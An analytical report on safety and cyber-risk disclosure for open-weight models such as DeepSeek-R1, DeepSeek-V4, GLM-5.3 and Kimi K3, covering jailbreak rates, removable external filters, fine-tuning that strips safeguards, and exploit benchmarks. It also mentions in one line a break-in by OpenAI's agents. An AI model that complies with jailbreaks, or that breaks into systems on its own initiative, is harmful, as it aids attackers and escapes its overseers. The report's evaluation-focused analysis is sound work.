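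The January 2025 preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* lists no safety section in its contents. After the experiments, it has a discussion, a conclusion and a single appendix naming the contributors.

*Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025. R1 may be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek added details about the model's training data and safety. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told the magazine that it is very hard to evaluate the risks of such systems unless developers share this kind of information.

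The Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), includes a short statement on ethics and safety. Guo and colleagues warn that a jailbreak could get R1 to produce dangerous content, such as a plan for making explosives, and that the model's stronger reasoning would make such plans more workable. They add that further fine-tuning could weaken its protections. They rate R1's safety as "moderate" on its own, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and "superior" with DeepSeek's external filter on.

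DeepSeek put the supporting tests in a supplement. In January 2026, it also posted a longer version of its preprint, with the same statement and a full safety report.

The warning about more workable plans is a claim about capability, which DeepSeek could have tested for cyber by asking R1 for attack code and checking whether the code ran. The safety report instead tests whether R1 gives harmful or biased answers. Its five parts are a description of the filter, six public benchmarks, an in-house set of questions, a translation of that set into 50 languages, and a set of jailbreaks.

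The filter first compares the user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If any match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with a list of 11 safety standards, and uses V3's response to decide whether to withdraw the answer. One of the standards forbids advice on hacking, stealing information, tampering with data and online fraud. The keyword step may miss an exploit request that looks like ordinary debugging. More importantly, the filter is not part of the weights, so an attacker can run the model without it, as with Meta's Llama Guard. DeepSeek recommends that other companies offering R1 as a service build a similar filter.

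The public benchmarks cover subjects such as scams, self-harm, social bias and hate speech. R1 averaged 95.0% with the filter and 85.9% without it. The largest difference was on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where removing the filter cut R1's score from 89.3% to 35.0%. DeepSeek attributes R1's weak performance there to copyright, because the model readily supplied song lyrics. Copyright may not be the full explanation, because the unfiltered score rose to 58.0% when DeepSeek scored only the final answer. This suggests that some of the harmful material was in R1's reasoning, which anyone who runs the weights can read.

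DeepSeek took the results for four of the six benchmarks from HELM, an independent testing site at Stanford University, and recorded them in April 2025. R1 had been available for download since January, so DeepSeek could not have used at least this part of the safety report when it decided to release the model.

### How much the safety report covers cyber

DeepSeek names cybercrime as a topic only for its in-house test. For that test, it wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 subcategories and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions across both languages. Cybercrime, which DeepSeek describes as attacks on networks and computer systems, comes under "illegal and criminal behavior", along with terrorism, gambling, drugs and cruelty to animals.

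DeepSeek published a score for that whole category but not for cybercrime. Without the filter, 28.9% of R1's answers in the category were unsafe. The published percentages are consistent with a category of 440 questions, made up of 11 subcategories of 40 questions each. If cybercrime is one of those subcategories, R1's roughly 127 unsafe answers could include all 40 of its cybercrime answers or none of them.

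Even a separate cybercrime score would have measured safeguards, not skill. DeepSeek used GPT-4o to label answers as unsafe, safe (a relevant answer with suitable warnings) or rejected, and found that these labels agreed with human judgements more than 95% of the time in a sample. But the labels concern ethics and safety, not whether the instructions would work, so an exploit that crashed on the first line could count as unsafe just like one that took over a server.

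DeepSeek concludes that R1 does "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal behaviour, but this is true only when R1 runs with a separate filter. With the filter, 6.6% of R1's answers were unsafe, compared with 14.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 12.3% for o1. Without it, 28.9% were unsafe, the highest share in the comparison. The unfiltered result is the one that applies to the weights DeepSeek released. It isn't directly comparable with the other companies' results, because DeepSeek tested their models with whatever outside filters they had.

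DeepSeek also scored the language test generously, giving five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. A model that rejected every question would get 80%. R1 scored 85.9% with the filter and 74.2% without it, about the same as GPT-4o (75.2%).

The jailbreak results say the most about the released weights. DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and combined them at random with its in-house questions.

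| Model | Unsafe answers to direct questions | Unsafe answers with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The rating of R1 as comparable to GPT-4o matches the results on direct questions but not on jailbreaks, where R1's unsafe rate was nearly three times as high. R1 was also much easier to jailbreak than V3, although DeepSeek built both on the same base model. DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing R1's jailbreak rate, which implies that an attacker with the weights would rarely meet a refusal, even without fine-tuning. The safety report does not measure R1's cyber capability, so it does not show what the attacker could then do with R1's help.

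The report's results also leave out six smaller models that DeepSeek released with R1. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. They range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, so people can run them on much cheaper hardware. DeepSeek published coding scores for all six, and the best scored 57.5% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 32.9% for GPT-4o. The smaller models could be more or less safe than R1, because they didn't go through the final stage of reinforcement learning in which DeepSeek trained R1 with a safety reward.

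### The V4 preview

DeepSeek released the V4 preview in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both carry the permissive MIT licence. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4-Pro's coding with that of other leading models:

| Benchmark | V4-Pro | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
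|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6% | 80.2% | – | 80.8% | – |
| SWE-bench Pro | 55.4% | 58.6% | 58.4% | 57.3% | 57.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.2% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 77.5% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 67.9% | 66.7% | 63.5% | 65.4% | 75.1% |
| Codeforces rating | 3206 | – | – | – | 3168 |

DeepSeek left some results for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 blank in its table because the services running those models were too busy to respond to its queries. The table is useful for comparing coding ability, but it cannot show what Moonshot or Z.ai published about cyber capabilities.

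V4-Pro scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic had published a CyberGym score for Opus 4.6, but DeepSeek published none for V4-Pro, so readers could compare how well the two models repair software but not how well they trigger its vulnerabilities.

DeepSeek describes its coding tests in enough detail for others to run similar ones. The model worked in an internal harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It could take up to 500 steps and had a context window of up to 512,000 tokens. DeepSeek noted that some Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks had faulty environments. It reported the score on the original set for consistency, and said V4-Pro got about 72% on a corrected subset.

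For the Codeforces rating, DeepSeek used 114 problems from 14 top-division contests held between May and November 2025. It generated 32 solutions to each problem, drew ten at random and treated them as a series of submissions. It then worked out where the model would have placed among the human contestants, penalizing failed attempts. DeepSeek says V4-Pro would rank 23rd among the site's human competitors.

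The evaluation section also lists benchmarks for general knowledge, mathematics, long documents, web search and office work. None of them is a cyber benchmark.

DeepSeek probably did not omit cyber results for lack of resources. CyberGym had been public since 2025, and it requires little beyond what DeepSeek's coding harness already provided. DeepSeek had also built a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated test environments at once, including full virtual machines with any operating system. For its other evaluations, it compared V4-Pro with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 3,170 practical writing tasks in Chinese and 2,837 creative ones. It also surveyed 85 of its own developers and researchers, 52% of whom said V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model.

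The V4 report has no counterpart to R1's safety report. It contains no jailbreak tests, harmful-question scores or ethics statement. Its discussion of limitations covers the complexity of the model's design and two training techniques that DeepSeek does not fully understand. DeepSeek's model card on the V4-Pro download page repeats the benchmark tables and has no safety section either.

DeepSeek thus published less about possible harm for V4-Pro than for R1, although V4-Pro was much more capable. R1 could not use tools and solved about half of SWE-bench Verified, while V4-Pro could use a command line for hundreds of steps and solved four-fifths of the benchmark. DeepSeek may have published less because R1's safety material came out of peer review, which the V4 preview had not been through. It may also have been saving such material for the final version, but people could already download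 the preview's weights.

The cyber skills of DeepSeek's two V4 models are hard to infer from their coding scores. V4-Flash trailed V4-Pro by less than two points on SWE-bench Verified but by 11 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. If the gap in cyber skill were as small as the first, an attacker could use the cheaper V4-Flash and lose almost no capability, but if it were as large as the second, V4-Pro would be clearly more dangerous. Results also depend on how long the model thinks before acting. V4-Pro scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with its reasoning mode off and 67.9% at the highest setting, so a single cyber score would have been hard to interpret unless DeepSeek stated the setting.

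DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by about three to six months. It based this estimate on reasoning benchmarks, so the figure does not measure a lag in cyber capabilities.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's assessment of the model records what Z.ai had reported in each area CAISI tested. Z.ai had called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed its coding capability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI states that Z.ai had reported no benchmark results for cyber capability, agent security or safeguards.

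This evidence is second-hand but fairly strong, because CAISI used Z.ai's reported results as one of its sources and cites both the launch post and the model card. However, CAISI's statement covers only benchmark results, so the documents may still discuss cyber risk in their text.

The three missing kinds of result matter to different people. Cyber capability scores would help defenders judge what attackers could do with the model. Safeguard scores matter mainly to companies that offer GLM-5.2 to the public and do not want it to help criminals. Agent security, meaning resistance to prompt injection, matters to any business that lets GLM-5.2 handle its correspondence. Z.ai was promoting the model for long, independent tasks, in which it would process a lot of text written by strangers.

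In an assessment dated 8 July, 22 days after the release, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model at cyber work when it came out. Until then, people could download the model but had only Z.ai's coding claims to suggest how capable it might be at cyberattacks.

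## Release documents that print cyber scores or assess cyber risk

DeepSeek and Z.ai both featured cyber scores prominently in their mid-August 2026 releases. On 13 August, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, the final version of V4-Pro, and reported that the model reproduced 83.3% of the flaws in CyberGym. The next day, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with a CyberGym score of 84.5% and results on two exploit-building benchmarks. DeepSeek had first published a cyber score two weeks earlier. Z.ai had first published one in February, but published none with GLM-5.2 in June.

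### When each score first appeared

Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5*, from February 2026, lists scores of 43.2% on CyberGym and 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified in the same table. It also gives CyberGym scores of 41.3% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 17.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Meta later gave the same figure for K2.5, so both companies may have taken it from an earlier publication, perhaps Moonshot's own.

The *GLM-5.1* card followed in April with a score of 68.7%, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (66.6%) and GPT-5.4 (66.3%). It also raised GLM-5's score to 48.3% but gave no reason for the change.

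| Model | Release | CyberGym score | When the developer first published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 43.2%, later 48.3% | At release |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 68.7% | At release |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 77.2% | August, with GLM-5.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 84.5% | Two weeks before the weights |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash preview | April 2026 | 38.7% | 31 July, with V4-Flash-0731 |
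| DeepSeek-V4-Pro preview | April 2026 | 52.7% | 31 July, with V4-Flash-0731 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | July 2026 | 76.7% | At release |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | August 2026 | 83.3% | At release |

People could download GLM-5.2 for about two months before Z.ai reported its score of 77.2%. The delay is hard to explain, since the score was well above GLM-5.1's and would have made good publicity in June. Z.ai may not have run the test by then, or may have preferred not to advertise the result.

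DeepSeek first published cyber scores in the model card for V4-Flash-0731, the final version of its smaller model. The card also gave scores for the two April previews, which had been downloadable for three months. On CyberGym, the V4-Flash preview scored 14 points below the V4-Pro preview, a gap that could not be worked out from their coding results.

The late scores also suggest that the V4-Pro preview was weaker at cyber work than its coding scores implied. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but scored 14 points below the CyberGym result Anthropic published for that model. The two companies used different agents, so the size of the gap is approximate.

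### DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813

NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), a page for customers who want to run the model, reproduces DeepSeek's results on ten benchmarks, of which CyberGym is the only cyber test. The final model scored higher than the preview on all ten. Its score rose from 72.1% to 87.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 12.8% to 62.7% on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark.

DeepSeek ran the public coding-agent tests in a minimal version of its own harness, with the model's reasoning set to maximum. The accompanying notes don't give a time limit, the number of attempts, or how much information the model received about each CyberGym flaw. The amount of information can change the score severalfold. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian IT company Noze, cites the benchmark's own tests of GPT-4.1, which succeeded on 3.45% of tasks with the least information and 17.12% with the most.

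DeepSeek also changed one of the comparison scores. Its 31 July table gave Claude Opus 4.8 a CyberGym score of 83.1%. Two weeks later, the table gave Opus 78.3% and listed 83.1% for Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. Meta and Z.ai both report about 78% for Opus, so the first table was probably wrong. It put V4-Flash-0731 more than six points behind Opus, but with the later score the gap is less than two.

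The CyberGym score indicates that V4-Pro is very good at triggering flaws that someone has described to it. DeepSeek's table has no result for turning such flaws into working attacks. NVIDIA does not assess cyber risk on its page either, and it advises developers who use the model to address misuse themselves.

### GLM-5.3's scores

Z.ai published more in its model card for *GLM-5.3*, which covers CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym and describes how Z.ai ran each. ExploitGym has 869 exploit-building tasks, some of them in V8, and the table below gives the number each model solved. Dashes mark cells that are empty in the copy of the card that a Hugging Face user, Coder40-95, posted in *GLM-5.3-GGUF*. That copy gives no DeepSeek scores for ExploitBench or ExploitGym.

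| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, 2 hours | ExploitGym, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 105 | 130 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 29 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 36 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 83.3% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 78.5% | 28.8% | 14 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 40.0% | 80 | 120 |
| Claude Fable 5 (see below) | 83.8% | 78.0% | 181 | 247 |
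| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 216 | 293 |

Sources disagree about which Anthropic model the second-to-last row describes. Z.ai's card labels it "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* also names Fable 5. But eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) and KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* give the same scores to Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. KrASIA uses the name Fable 5 elsewhere in its article, so it probably didn't confuse the two models.

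If the scores belong to Fable 5, they may understate what it could do without safeguards, because "fallback" in the label apparently means that a weaker model takes over when the safeguards stop Fable 5 from answering. If they belong to Mythos 5, Z.ai compared a model that anyone would soon be able to download with one that most people cannot use. Either way, GLM-5.3 is far behind Anthropic's model at building exploits.

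GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym, where Z.ai calls it state of the art, is small enough to be due to chance. It scored 84.5% against another model's 83.8%, a difference of about 11 tasks out of 1,507. Each result comes from a single attempt per task, and with this many tasks each score has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points.

Z.ai removed each project's version history and blocked all but a few essential websites so that GLM-5.3 could not look up the answers. It ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with maximum reasoning and no time limit. In February, it had limited GLM-5 to 250 minutes per task and a quarter as much text in each reply. The looser limits may explain some of the rise from GLM-5's 43.2% to GLM-5.3's 84.5%.

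As of 18 August, the CyberGym maintainers' leaderboard did not list GLM-5.3, according to Noze. It did list GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, because Z.ai had submitted their results.

### Reading the exploit scores

GLM-5.3 improved more clearly on the exploit benchmarks. It more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score and solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks. According to KrASIA, Z.ai acknowledged that the model was still better at reviewing code and finding flaws than at deeper exploitation.

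The two-hour and six-hour time limits in ExploitGym favour fast models. To apply them, Z.ai recalculated the time each model spent generating text, using a standard speed of 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3, 40 for Kimi K3 and 47 for Qwen3.8-Max, and then added the time spent on everything else, such as running tools.

If we ignore that other time, GLM-5.3 could generate about 828,000 tokens in two hours, while K3 could generate only 288,000 in two hours and 864,000 in six. With roughly equal token budgets, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and K3 solved 70, a much smaller lead than the 105 to 36 in the two-hour results. Speed is useful to an attacker, but it depends on the hardware and the hosting company as well as the model. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, for instance, lists GLM-5.3 at 90 tokens per second, not 115.

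On ExploitBench, Z.ai kept to the official turn limit and pooled the capability flags from three rounds of testing. The resulting 54.4% is an average, so it could mean that GLM-5.3 usually got about halfway towards controlling the program, or that it took full control in some cases and failed early in others. The difference matters to defenders, but Z.ai's card does not give a count of full takeovers. GLM-5.3 may also have captured some flags through a flaw other than the intended one. Noze points out that in the benchmark's original tests, models captured between 36.4% and 83.1% of their flags through the intended flaw.

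Z.ai may not have produced the comparison scores on ExploitBench itself, since its notes for that benchmark describe running only GLM-5.3. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government testers had already given GLM-5.2 24% and K3 32%, which match the figures in Z.ai's table once rounded. If Z.ai took its figures from the government tests, at least part of its comparison comes from outside testing.

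### How unexpected the cyber skill was

The model card says that as Z.ai scaled up post-training, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text from a large collection of documents. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training.

Z.ai used reinforcement learning on a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai could not build enough of these by hand, so it had AI agents build many of them. A separate agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the model's attempts. Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished or untouched one.

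Z.ai deliberately included some security tasks and rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding vulnerabilities, so it intended the model to improve on CyberGym. But the skill grew surprisingly fast and extended surprisingly far into building exploits, which DeepLearning.AI's article describes as going beyond what Z.ai intended.

Z.ai called these capabilities "emergent" in the headline of its announcement, which makes them sound more accidental than they were. Finding a flaw and exploiting it require much of the same understanding of how a program fails. A developer that trains a model to find flaws should expect it to get somewhat better at exploiting them, and should test for this during training.

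The result also matters for models that are already public. Z.ai got these gains without a new base model, less than two months after it released GLM-5.2's weights. Another well-funded group could have tried to get similar gains by training those weights further. It would have needed expertise like Z.ai's and a comparable set of tasks, which most criminals lack but some governments might have.

### The vulnerability ledger

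Z.ai launched a public register of security flaws on the day it announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios, Z.ai claims its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. On 18 August, the register listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, with 1,097 findings rated critical or high.

These findings differ from benchmark results because they concern previously uncatalogued flaws in real software. But outsiders could check very little of this evidence at the time, because only 53 findings, about 2%, were public. The other 2,383 were under embargo to give maintainers time to repair the flaws before attackers learned about them.

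The register also does not measure what GLM-5.3 can do alone. The security company Clouditera Security submitted 1,364 of the findings, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University another 325. Noze concludes that the numbers reflect a disclosure programme with many participants, not a model. To judge the model, a reader would need to know which version of GLM each contributor used, how much people helped it and how many false alarms they discarded. False alarms can be very common. CyberGym reports that 759 crashes from a search for new flaws led to only nine distinct, previously unknown vulnerabilities after human review.

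### The two-week delay

Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety and security controls. People could still use the model through Z.ai's paid services, but the company reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for selected partners and verified users. eWeek reports that Z.ai also added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests while allowing defensive testing.

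Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. The delay also gave defenders some notice, because they knew from the launch scores roughly how capable the model would be.

Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, as promised. It had spent the two-week delay on a safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model card does not mention the delay, name the partners, describe what they tested or report what they found. It also does not include refusal rates, jailbreak results or the level of capability at which Z.ai would have kept the weights private.

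The cyber scores on the card are the same as those Z.ai announced on 14 August. Z.ai may have released the same weights it tested before the delay. Any hardening would then be outside the weights, for example in filters on Z.ai's own service, and people who download the model would not get it. Or Z.ai may have changed the weights without publishing new scores, in which case the published scores describe a slightly different model.

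*GLM-5.3*, an article on the German technology site KIberblick, concludes that outsiders cannot tell what the two weeks achieved. Its author, Patrick Cornelißen, thinks the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest. Even the most heavily compressed version takes up 217 GB, and he argues that anyone with suitable hardware could have paid $20 for access to a commercial model instead. But he also notes that no provider can block someone who runs their own copy, and that attackers can rent the hardware.

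GLM-5.3's licence adds one safety condition. A company that sells access to AI models and, with its affiliates, earns more than $10 billion in 12 consecutive months must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The rule could improve safeguards at the largest cloud companies, but it does not apply to individuals or criminal groups, who fall below the threshold and might ignore a licence anyway.

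Z.ai defended the release by arguing that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to those whom closed-model companies select, the journalists Baptista and Chen reported. It also offered to audit selected open-source projects. In a recent example that supported its argument, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after American models refused to help, according to Axios.

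Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's announcement and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills close to the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to discourage such releases, but Z.ai conceded that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. The restrictions on sensitive functions could therefore bind everyone for only two weeks, after which they applied only to customers of Z.ai's own service.

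### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports scores on dozens of benchmarks for coding, office work, reasoning and vision, but includes no separate cyber test or assessment of cyber risk. DeepSeek and Z.ai both list K3 at 80.0% on CyberGym, so they may have used the same source, possibly another Moonshot publication.

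Moonshot mentions cyber in a footnote about its in-house coding benchmark, which has 80 tasks, including some on cybersecurity and safety. Moonshot does not give the number of such tasks or K3's score on them. The footnote includes refusal counts for rival models but not for K3. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber guard caught 10 of the 80 tasks, GPT-5.5 refused three, and Fable 5 refused one and fell back on 13 others.

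These refusals may affect the ranking. K3 scored 72.9% on the benchmark and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8%. If Moonshot counted Sol's ten blocked tasks as failures, that could have lowered Sol's score by up to 12.5 percentage points, more than K3's 8.1-point lead. Part of K3's apparent advantage in coding may come from doing security work that Sol's safeguards blocked. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the counts, which readers need to see this possible effect.

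*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a dedicated government evaluation, came out before the model's weights did. It placed K3 significantly below the most recent cyber-capable frontier models.

DeepSeek's next technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), is mainly about making long tasks cheaper to run. In the introduction, DeepSeek describes the model's strengths in reasoning, agent work and images, and claims that it can complete more than 95% of real-world tasks. DeepSeek says that it used standard training methods and that the important changes were in the data, with automated systems producing tasks at large scale. Z.ai had raised GLM-5.3's cyber skill in much the same way. The table of contents lists many sections on design, training and evaluation but none on safety or misuse.

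### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI asked how capable gpt-oss could become if a skilled and well-resourced group fine-tuned it to cause harm. They made such a version themselves and tested its biological and cyber capabilities. They compared it with models including OpenAI's closed o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

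The modified gpt-oss still did worse on cyber tasks than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" cyber threshold in its risk framework. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was also below the threshold, and the study contributed to its decision to release the weights.

This test is much more useful for a release decision than a row in a benchmark table. Z.ai's scores show what GLM-5.3 can do as Z.ai configured it, and the company presents them on the card as evidence of a better product. Wallace and colleagues measured what others could modify gpt-oss to do, which is what matters once a developer has given up control of a model. They also compared the result with a threshold that OpenAI had set beforehand.

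Z.ai's figures allow a rough comparison with other open-weight models. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 added almost nothing to what people could already download, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 had come out two weeks before GLM-5.3's weights with a score of 83.3%. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks in six hours, while Kimi K3, the best of the other open-weight models in the table, solved 70. A risk assessment could reasonably have called the release unimportant based on the CyberGym result, but not based on the ExploitGym result.

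GLM-5.3 can also be compared with Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released only with added protections because of its possible "high" cyber risk. Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had scored 59.0% on CyberGym and 0.8% on ExploitGym. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym and, with six hours per task, 15.0% on ExploitGym. The companies ran the tests differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. By Meta's standard, GLM-5.3 would probably have needed strong safeguards before release, which a developer cannot guarantee for a model with open weights. Z.ai was free to use another standard, or to decide that the benefits to defenders outweighed the risk, but it did not publish a standard.

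OpenAI's approach also has weaknesses. A better-funded or more inventive group might get more out of the same weights than OpenAI did when it estimated the worst case. An estimate that is accurate on release day can also soon be too low. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai more than tripled GLM-5.2's ExploitGym results through further training, without changing the base model.

Judging a model against those already available can let the total risk keep growing, because every release can look acceptable if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. The next developer can now defend a release by comparing its model with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that solves 130 ExploitGym tasks.

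## Surveys of disclosure and what the law requires

Comparisons across many developers suggest that the gaps in disclosure at DeepSeek and Z.ai were normal for open-weight models. Developers tend to publish much more about what their models do well than about the harm the models could do. Laws in Europe and California now require some developers to assess risks, but the laws' thresholds leave out many open-weight models, and the public may see only a summary of the assessments.

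### Safeguards that outlast release

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) looked for safeguards that still matter once people have the weights, so they ignored filters, which users can switch off. They ranked organisations by total Hugging Face downloads as of 15 October 2025 and took the top ten that had released a general-purpose model that year. For each organisation, they read the technical report or model card for its most downloaded model.

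The researchers checked each document for five safeguards: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to resist tampering, testing it after tampering, releasing it in stages, and tracing copies and modified versions. Tampering here means changing the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it to comply with harmful requests. They recorded whether each safeguard went unmentioned or was covered in up to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper.

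Six of the ten documents described data filtering. Alibaba (Qwen3) and Google (Gemma 3) described it in three sentences or fewer, OpenAI (gpt-oss), NVIDIA (Nemotron-Nano) and Microsoft (Phi-4) in a paragraph, and IBM (Granite 3.3) in a section. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, in its separate worst-case study of gpt-oss. No document mentioned any of the other three safeguards. Of the 50 entries (five safeguards for each of ten documents), 43 were "no mention", including all five for DeepSeek-R1 and all five for Z.ai's GLM-4.5.

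Tampering tests are the most relevant of the five to cyber risk, because they show what an attacker could get from the weights. Data filtering is harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking skills without also removing defensive ones, since the two overlap so much. Some of the filtering developers described also happened late in training, when a model may already have learned the dangerous material.

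A developer with a blank entry may still have used a safeguard without writing about it, or may have decided that the available methods did not work well enough. The survey measured the length of each description, not its quality, and left out ordinary safety tests. DeepSeek-R1 has five blanks even though DeepSeek published jailbreak results for the unfiltered model. Neither Meta nor Mistral is among the ten, and the sample predates the first cyber scores from DeepSeek and Z.ai.

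### Safety wording in 500 model cards

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample and a cruder measure. They took the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and searched their cards for safety keywords from a NIST guide to the risks of generative AI. Of these models, 498 had a card, 376 had some safety-specific content, and only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which states what people may not do with the model.

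The researchers then compared the number of keywords with the number of downloads. They fitted several kinds of curve, and all had an R² below 0.01, meaning that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in safety wording. The wording was much more closely related to who developed the model. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many keywords and Qwen cards few, and when the researchers grouped the cards by the similarity of their text, several developers' cards formed distinct clusters.

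This suggests that company habits shape documentation more than user demand does. But the evidence is weaker than the tiny R² implies, because every model in the sample is popular. A comparison with obscure models might have shown a difference.

The keyword counts are even less reliable as a measure of cyber reporting. "Information security" was the most common of the 12 topics and appeared in 288 cards. Its keywords include "cyber", "malware" and "hacking", but also "capabilities", "availability" and "integrity". A card would therefore count if it contained the phrase "coding capabilities" or the sentence "we did not test for cyber risk".

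Chae and colleagues criticise cards that warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without saying what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed. They propose replacing these with a standard safety card that covers jailbreaks, refusals and the models that influenced training. But numerical benchmarks are optional on the new card and it has no dedicated field for cyber capability, so a developer could complete it carefully without reporting the model's cyber capabilities.

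### Two indices that score companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each adequate disclosure. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores. Meta submitted its own report, while the researchers compiled those for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral from public documents. Z.ai did not respond to the researchers and has no score.

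Five of the indicators concern risk. A company earns points for listing the risks it considered, publishing risk results when it releases the model, giving outsiders the code and prompts to reproduce them, naming outside bodies that tested the model before release, and naming the parties it hired to evaluate risk. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results at release, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results. DeepSeek's safety report on R1 could not have earned the point for risk results because it came out months after the model.

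The index does not cover cyber specifically, so a company could earn every risk point without running a cyber test. Also, its Mistral entry is for Mistral Medium 3, which people could use only through Mistral's API, so the entry is little evidence about the company's open-weight releases.

Meta's total was 29 points lower than in 2024, and Mistral's was 37 points lower. Wan, Klyman and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter, so the new scoring may explain part of each drop. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information.

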